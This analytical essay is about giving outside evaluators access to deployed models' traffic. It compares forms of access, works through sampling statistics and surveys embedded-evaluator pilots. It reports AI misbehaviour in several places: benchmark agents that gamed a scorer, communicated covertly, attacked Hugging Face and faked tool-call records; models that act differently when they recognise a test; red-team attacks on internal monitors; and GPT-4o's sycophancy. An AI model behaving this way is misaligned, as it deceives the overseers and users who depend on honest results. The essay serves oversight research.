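# Giving Outside Evaluators Real-Time Access to Production Model Traffic

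## What would it mean to let an outside evaluator watch a deployed model's traffic?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their AI models on computers they own or rent, and every user request passes through those machines. The requests, together with the model's responses and actions, make up the model's production traffic. Developers can study this traffic to learn how people use a model and where it goes wrong. Outside evaluators, who test a model but aren't part of the company that built it, mostly cannot see it. They judge a model by tests they run before its release or at intervals afterwards. Under the proposal for real-time access, a developer would let them see the traffic, or figures computed from it, while people are using the model.

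Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has begun to receive employee-like access at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot in which METR and three other organisations are taking part. But what employees are allowed to see varies a good deal, so employee-like access doesn't necessarily include model traffic.

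### What a log can hold

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant built on a developer's model, and a parent asks it how much of a fever medicine to give a small child. The pharmacy's software adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions (such as to answer only questions about medicines), and sends it with the question through the developer's API, the interface other software uses to call the model. The model may first produce reasoning text, intermediate working that the parent usually doesn't see. It may also make a tool call, a request to another program, to look up the medicine in the pharmacy's database. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes its response.

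Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, runs safety software alongside them. Classifiers, models that sort text and images into categories, scan prompts and responses for harmful content and rate its severity. The results help another system spot recurring abuse.

A full log of the exchange could therefore hold the system prompt, the parent's question, the reasoning text, the tool call and its result, the response, the time, the model version, the account that sent the request and any safety flags. Developers may not keep all of this. OpenAI tells its API customers that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and that it keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or the need to prevent harm requires longer. It classes account details, usage statistics and billing records separately, as system data. In the pharmacy's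 case the account belongs to the pharmacy, so the log might contain only what the parent typed about themselves and their child, though the child's age, weight and symptoms may be enough to identify the parent. If the tool belongs to a third company, that company's rules govern the data it receives.

The choice between live and stored data affects which users an evaluator can see. Under a contract term called zero data retention, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and responses after processing the request. (OpenAI makes an exception for images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.) OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges a safety drawback: some serious risks may show only across several interactions, but the existing safety systems compatible with the term examine each interaction by itself. An evaluator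 who worked only from stored logs would miss these customers' conversations, though a count made while the model is answering could include them if the contract allowed it.

For an audit, the technical details in a log matter as much as the conversation. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), logs should capture inputs, outputs, model versions, system settings, alerts and recorded failures, and the operator should protect them against unauthorised alteration. Without the model version, nobody can tell whether bad answers began with an update. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking hiring systems against the EU's AI Act, adds the identifiers of any outside components and asks who may "read, query, or export" the logs. An evaluator might get one of these permissions without the others.

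Sending logs to outside software is already common. OpenAI, for example, lets business and university customers connect their ChatGPT workspace logs to their own compliance and security tools. Those customers choose who receives their logs, but an outside evaluator would have access to the traffic of many customers, most of whom had not chosen to share it with the evaluator.

### Testing a model and watching its use

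A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its public release, usually with prompts written for the test. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort what outside evaluators receive into access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access runs from black-box (the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs) through grey-box (access to some of the internal workings) to white-box (access to all of them, and the ability to train the model further). Time is often short. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that, until recently, outside tests often covered only the final version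 of a model, shortly before release.

None of these scales measures access to traffic. An evaluator could have full white-box access before release without seeing any public requests, because the public isn't using the model yet.

An evaluator watching traffic has to find out what users asked and then decide whether the answers were bad. This is harder than running a test, where the evaluator picks the questions, can repeat them, and often knows what a good answer looks like. But a test can show only that a model will give a dangerous dose under some prompt, while traffic can show how often it gives one to people who needed to know the right one. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement once a system is at least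 partly in working operation. They want it alongside testing because most tests take place in controlled settings and a model may answer the same input differently each time.

They also divide monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are. Traffic is more useful for monitoring some of these than others. A log can show that the assistant recommended a dangerous dose, but not whether the parent gave it to the child, unless the parent comes back and mentions it.

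### Five choices inside the word "access"

Access to production traffic can mean seeing one number, computed from all traffic and updated every second, or reading a hundred full conversations one month after they took place. Any arrangement has to specify five things.

Delay is the time between a conversation and when the evaluator sees it. It may be seconds or weeks. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, a longer delay may leave the evaluator nothing to look at.

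The evaluator may see all of the traffic, a random sample, or only the conversations that the developer's classifiers flagged. An evaluator who sees only flagged conversations can learn how many of the flags were false alarms, but needs some unflagged ones too to learn what the classifiers missed.

The level of detail runs from bare counts to the complete text with reasoning and tool calls.

Someone also has to choose the questions, and that choice limits what an evaluator learns, however rich the records are. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts the outside investigation that followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by autonomous OpenAI agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand.

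The last choice is what the evaluator may do with a finding: warn the developer privately, publish it, notify a regulator, or even force a model's withdrawal. In the same investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

Goyal and colleagues give a reason not to rank arrangements simply from less access to more. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see. Queries and size mattered more than seeing the internals when the auditors estimated whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but seeing the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a response to one input as the response to another. They name logs as another resource that could be studied this way but did not include them, so how logs compare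 with other kinds of access remains unmeasured. The value of watching traffic probably also depends on what the evaluator is trying to find.

### One fault under three forms of access

These choices combine into roughly three forms of access. With summary access, the evaluator sees only live counts and topic summaries computed from the traffic. With query access, the evaluator runs their own analyses on logs inside a secured environment and takes out only approved results. With stream access, the evaluator receives the conversations themselves, or a sample of them, as they happen.

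Suppose the developer updates the model behind the pharmacy's assistant, and the new version gives dangerous medical advice more often. The figures are invented. The model handles 2 million conversations about medicines a day, and the number with a dangerous dose rises from 200 a day (1 in 10,000) to 600 (3 in 10,000).

Under summary access, the evaluator sees a chart of medicine conversations and a chart of safety flags. If the classifiers caught every dangerous dose, the number of flags would jump by 400 within a day. But a wrong dose in calm, competent prose looks much like a right one. If the classifiers catch only one in twenty and also raise 5,000 false alarms a day, the total goes from about 5,010 to about 5,030. The evaluator couldn't detect that increase on the chart, because chance alone moves a count of that size by about 70 from one day to the next.

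Under query access, the evaluator can write a program that finds every response stating a dose, compares it with a reference table, and counts the mismatches for each model version. If the program reads doses reliably, a rise from 200 mismatches to 600 would be obvious on the first day, and a second query might trace it to doses for children under a certain weight. The evaluator gets a table of counts but no conversations. This works only if someone thinks to check doses, the results are approved, and the older logs still exist for comparison.

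An evaluator with a live stream of a random 1 per cent of conversations would see 20,000 medicine conversations a day. About 2 of these contained a dangerous dose before the update, and about 6 do after it. With an average of 2, a day with 6 or more happens by chance about once in sixty days, so one bad day proves little. Over a week the expected numbers are 14 and 42, a difference too large to put down to chance. The stream is therefore slower than the query to reveal the change, even though it is more "live". But it lets the evaluator notice problems nobody was looking for. For instance, the evaluator might see that the parents who got wrong answers had typed the child's weight in pounds and the model had read it as kilograms. The stream also gives an outsider access to what thousands of parents wrote about their children.

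### Continuous monitoring in the auditing proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for combining occasional audits with continuous monitoring. It proposes that independent auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models. It warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so it proposes checking each thing about as often as it changes. Auditors would review areas such as governance, safety culture and incident response in depth every year or half-year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Automated monitoring would continuously track whatever changes fastest and raise an alert when a system departs from the state the auditors certified. A certificate would lapse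 or drop a level when its assumptions no longer held.

How much of this an audit includes depends on its AI Assurance Level (AAL), which rates how far others can rely on the audit's conclusion on a four-step scale. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

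| Level | Length of audit | Evidence includes | Estimated cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; a check that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
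| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access; detailed logs; automated detection of changes | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logging throughout; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues want four fast-changing items monitored continuously: "API behavior, configuration, drift, user behavior patterns". An auditor can check API behaviour by sending test prompts to the live system. Configuration includes system prompts, filter thresholds and the rules that route a request to one model or another, all of which an auditor can read from the settings. Drift is change from what the auditor examined. Only user behaviour patterns require data from real use, and for those, summary access in the form of counts may be enough. Their long list of what companies might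 open to auditors, which they stress is incomplete, includes production dashboards, system logs and user complaints, but not users' conversations. In the pharmacy case, such monitoring would detect the new model version at once and could trigger a suspension of the certificate pending review, but it would not by itself find the wrong doses.

Others have proposed continuous checks, or outside access to data, for different purposes. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes researcher Deb Raji's plan for a regulator to obtain company data for certified third-party auditors, so that they could gather evidence of harm to the people an algorithm affects. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, might share its own powers of access. Auditors would then have company records, though not necessarily live ones. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez,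 Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists continuous auditing as one option for a function that reports to a company's own board. The company could outsource this function, which might read logs and monitoring systems. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* also calls for real-time monitoring, to catch falling performance, unusual outputs and deliberate manipulation of the system. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor deployed systems, but leave open who should do the monitoring and how often.

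## How much of this do outside evaluators have today?

By December 2026, Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices, and OpenAI had signed agreements to do so for weeks or months at a time. Some of these evaluators can examine unreleased models, training records and a company's internal use of its own models. No public evidence so far shows that any of them receive customers' conversations, whether live, delayed or as a sample.

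### The starting point: tests through an API

Until this year, most outside evaluators got a model to test and some paperwork. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, selected results from its own tests and, for several organisations, the models' reasoning text. OpenAI also agreed not to retain testers' prompts where needed. Its published sample contract terms treat information about its customers as confidential, so a tester who came across customer data could not disclose it without permission.

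METR (2026) received a similar package for its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could query the final model and a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual guardrails) and read the raw reasoning text. It also had a setup guide and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Apart from those answers, METR was studying the model's responses to METR's own queries.

### Anthropic: Accenture, SecureBio and six people from METR

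Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a September 2026 essay to embed evaluators in the company. On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic is paying for this, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

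Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". Its examples included watching models develop during training, following decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speaking directly to staff. The examples did not include reading customers' conversations, but the company also said that it was still working out many of the details and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see.

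Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more concrete. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic may require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto the conclusions.

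The comparison with the risk assessment team gives "employee-like" a fairly definite meaning. METR's access to traffic probably depends on what that team can see. METR's staff may be able to search conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, if the team can, but they would presumably get summaries if the team works from summaries prepared by another department. It is unclear which kind of access the team has, or how long the six will stay.

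METR's published work at Anthropic concerns AI research and development inside the company rather than customer traffic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much the staff's use of AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The access was therefore deep enough for METR to question a company judgement, though customer traffic would have been of little help on this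 subject.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which has built a test of AI models' virology knowledge. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations. The size and length of the SecureBio and Accenture engagements are unclear.

### OpenAI: four assessors with separate assignments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Ten days later the company published its principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to check its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. These activities range from training and evaluation to internal and external deployment. An assessor judging whether a safeguard works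 in external deployment, which includes use by the public, would have good reason to ask for production traffic.

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November cover less than that. OpenAI said the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Two of the assessors give more detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth assessor, the company Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

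| Assessor | People and length | Subject | What OpenAI opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | In the first stage: selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Unclear | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved model versions, of the model's attempts at tasks, and of monitoring records, all from that run |
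| Transluce | Number of people unclear; six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw reasoning text; selected tests; many transcripts from past training and test runs |
| Goodfire | Unclear | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | Model internals |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. Reward hacking is getting the reward without doing the task properly.) The assessors work on site, in what OpenAI calls a secure environment.

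Apollo Research has the assignment closest to watching a model in use. One of the four claims it will test is that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. The quoted list of what Apollo will receive covers only the first stage of its work, and OpenAI's monitors have already flagged the behaviour on it. To test the claim about internal use, Apollo will also need some records that the monitors did not flag, because those would include any attempt the monitors missed.

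METR can choose its own priorities within the one training run, and one of its aims is to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test the monitors. METR lists an earlier three-week exercise, published in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had already spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March. Outsiders can use such exercises to learn how much a developer's monitoring would catch, and they don't have to read what ordinary users wrote. However, both exercises dealt with monitoring inside the company.

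Transluce has published the most complete terms, which do not mention customers' conversations. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public should learn the outcome of any request for production logs. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. A major restriction in the meantime is that Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about it.

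Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the government institutes

Google and Meta have also given METR some access, though the public evidence is thinner. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal model, with access to the raw reasoning text, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; xAI was not among them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any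 human's knowledge. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it is closer to regular inspection than to continuous monitoring.

The government institutes are known mainly for testing models. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held. It is unclear whether either institute now sees any production traffic.

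### Internal use is a different kind of traffic

Most of the records that OpenAI is opening come from training and test runs, where the model works on set tasks and has no real user. Apollo Research may also look at internal deployment, where the user is an employee or an AI agent working for one, but that isn't production traffic either.

Internal use is a good place to start. As Apollo Research argued in September, some of the most severe risks may arise there, often long before release. A misaligned model might set up copies of itself to run unsupervised inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Employees also use models before the public can, often with access to valuable code. And a developer can probably share its employees' work logs more easily than the public's private questions.

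But staff and the public ask for different things. An assessor could read every request OpenAI's engineers made in a month and never see a parent ask how much fever medicine to give a child. The pharmacy assistant's wrong doses from the earlier example would not appear in any of the records OpenAI has listed, unless someone happened to write a test for them.

### What three investigators could see after the Hugging Face attack

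In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into test software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

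OpenAI then invited in three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on 29 July, but OpenAI asked them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The seven agreed questions covered, among other things, which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they collaborated, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions. The investigation's scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

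They also could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators had to rely on the records, and couldn't put the model back into the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently.

They also could not search OpenAI's systems for those records themselves. OpenAI put together datasets at their request. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. It chose these by a simpler rule, taking every agent run in the period that mentioned the message board's address. The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning.

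To check how complete their collection of transcripts was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. But many transcripts had small gaps, and in more than 7 per cent of them agents had deliberately faked the record of a tool call, mostly as small and obvious experiments. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made errors that they did not notice for some time.

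The arrangement resembled query access, but the logs came from test runs, OpenAI chose them, and the newest were about two weeks old when the investigators first arrived.

The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. An evaluator watching those test runs live would have had about three days to notice the board before the attack. Live access to customer traffic would have shown none of this, because no customer was involved.

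The investigators called the arrangement an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked for it. Goyal and colleagues are less satisfied, and cite the same limits as evidence that an auditor's authority remains unsettled even after a serious incident. Both views seem reasonable. OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone, and the second and third visits greatly improved the evidence. But that improvement depended on OpenAI repeatedly agreeing to requests that the investigators had no way to enforce.

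### Does OpenAI's pilot amount to "employee-level" access?

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo Research wanted something similar because, it argued, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. An evaluator who has only the model can't check that, but one who can look around the company and talk to the people who run the monitors has a much better chance.

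The November agreements fall short of this standard. Transluce acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the four assessors are good choices, but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment under the White House Accord, which it and other companies signed.

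NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports more detailed objections from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx points out that the assessors' access is narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Even Apollo Research may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx worries that outsiders won't know what they are missing unless employees tell them. An employee with a safety concern might well keep quiet if the company had to know about the conversation first.

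OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get formal statements from the company about things they have learned informally. It also says each assessor receives what their evaluation needs. Ahmad describes this as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

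The lack of standards is a weak reason by itself, since Anthropic noted the same lack in September and a month later gave METR's staff access close to that of its own risk team. Security is a stronger reason. OpenAI was already insisting on strict controls for sensitive access in 2025, and each extra person who can read source code or internal messages increases the risk of a leak. That risk could justify approving staff and keeping work on site. Supervising conversations with employees is harder to justify, because the employees already know the secrets and the assessors are bound to confidentiality.

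Still, "employee-level" is a poor measure of what an evaluator can see. OpenAI's researchers had no access to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so an evaluator with a researcher's permissions would not have had access either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter alongside access. The phrase is even less informative about access to production traffic. OpenAI could meet all of Von Arx's objections, including the one about Slack, without showing evaluators any customer conversations. It could also give an assessor a sample of those conversations while refusing everything Von Arx asks for.

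## What do tests before release miss that real traffic would show?

Tests before release may miss a failure because it is rare, because the test prompts don't resemble what people type, because the model responds differently to prompts that look like tests, or because the developer changes something afterwards. Real traffic helps with all of these problems, though not equally. OpenAI has gotten part of the benefit before release by replaying old conversations through a new model.

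### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction *p* of conversations, and an evaluator checks *n* of them chosen at random. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a failure happens once in a million conversations, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1 per cent chance of producing it. A million sampled conversations have about a 63 per cent chance rather than 100 per cent, because some samples of that size contain two or three failures and others none. For a 95 per cent chance, the evaluator needs about 3 million conversations, or roughly 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, gives an example of the same rule. With 100,000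 conversations, a failure must occur in about 0.003 per cent of them to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

Such a rare failure can still matter. The imaginary model behind the pharmacy's assistant handles 2 million conversations about medicines a day, so it would produce a one-in-a-million failure about twice a day. An evaluator with a live stream of 1 per cent of those conversations would need 50 days to see a million. Taking a larger sample would shorten that wait, but making the stream faster wouldn't.

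The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a failure, but someone still has to notice it and tell it apart from the false alarms. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, finding nothing ruled out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

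Testers, however, write prompts to provoke failures rather than sampling them at random, which raises *p*. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, 300 tries have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, no matter how rarely ordinary users would type anything like it. So the 1 per cent figure applies to failures nobody thought to provoke. For failures that testers can imagine, a few hundred hostile prompts may be more useful than a million ordinary conversations.

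### Prompts that don't resemble real use

Tests designed to provoke failures make it hard to tell how common those failures are. OpenAI publishes safety documents, called system cards, with its models. These include results on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that previously led models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these results with rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT.

| New model | Category | Unsafe responses in the test, old → new model | In real use, per 100,000 responses, old → new model |
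|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Harassment | 24.1% → 29.4% | 32.0 → 70.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |

GPT-5 produced harassment about 750 times as often in the test as in real use. This gap is not a flaw in the test, because OpenAI chose the prompts for causing trouble. But a model that does worse on the test often does no worse in real use. Between the two models, the rate of violent wrongdoing more than doubled in the test but nearly halved in real use. Neither model produced extremist content in the test, though the rate in real use rose from almost zero to 2 in 100,000.

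This is probably because the prompts record where older models failed, and a new model may fail somewhere else. Prompts written from scratch may instead be clearer than real users' messages. A tester checking the pharmacy's assistant would probably state the child's weight clearly and in kilograms, while a parent might give it in pounds, three messages after asking the question.

### Models that recognise a test

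Many models can detect that they are probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If this makes a model behave better during tests, the results will be too reassuring. The model could also behave worse, because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

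In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the experiment with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including some from 13 current tests. They chose the best questions for each model separately, because wording that worked well for one could work badly for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

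These scores depend partly on whose conversations serve as the "real" ones, since all the models rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources and warn that the mix is unlikely to match any one company's traffic, so a proper measurement needs the developer's own traffic for comparison.

Williams and colleagues, who had access to real traffic, asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the test transcripts as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and many of those came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

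A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 1.2 per cent of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 per cent in another, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

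Other tests prompt far fewer such remarks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which examines how models exploit loopholes in their tasks, describes visible awareness as extremely rare.

But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights using a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times each, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The models were hardly more likely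 to remark on being tested when answering the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Mythos Preview, with 6.5 per cent unspoken awareness and 0.8 per cent spoken.

A model's belief that it is being evaluated can change what it does. When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of the model o3 to remove thoughts about being evaluated, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, used a cruder method, starting each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in most models.

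This is good evidence that test results can make a model's values and honesty look better than they are. I expect awareness of being tested to matter less for plain mistakes, though the experiments did not measure those. A model that confuses pounds with kilograms has no obvious reason to do so less often in a test. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Real conversations would give such an evaluator evidence mostly free of this problem.

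### Changes after release

The UK AI Security Institute suggests retesting a model after significant changes, such as a model update, a new tool or a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). It also suggests retesting when outside developments, such as new software for running agents, let people get more out of the model. This works if someone knows something important has changed. Two well-documented cases from 2025 show how a developer can miss such a change.

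On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI said on 2 May that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

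An outside observer with live access might have caught the problem a day or two sooner at most, because OpenAI was watching its own traffic and users were already posting examples. Summary access could have misled the observer, since user ratings were among the signals that had made the update look good. Someone reading a sample of conversations would have been more likely to notice the flattery. The larger benefit would probably have been a second opinion, from someone with no stake in the launch, on whether the testers' unease outweighed the good figures.

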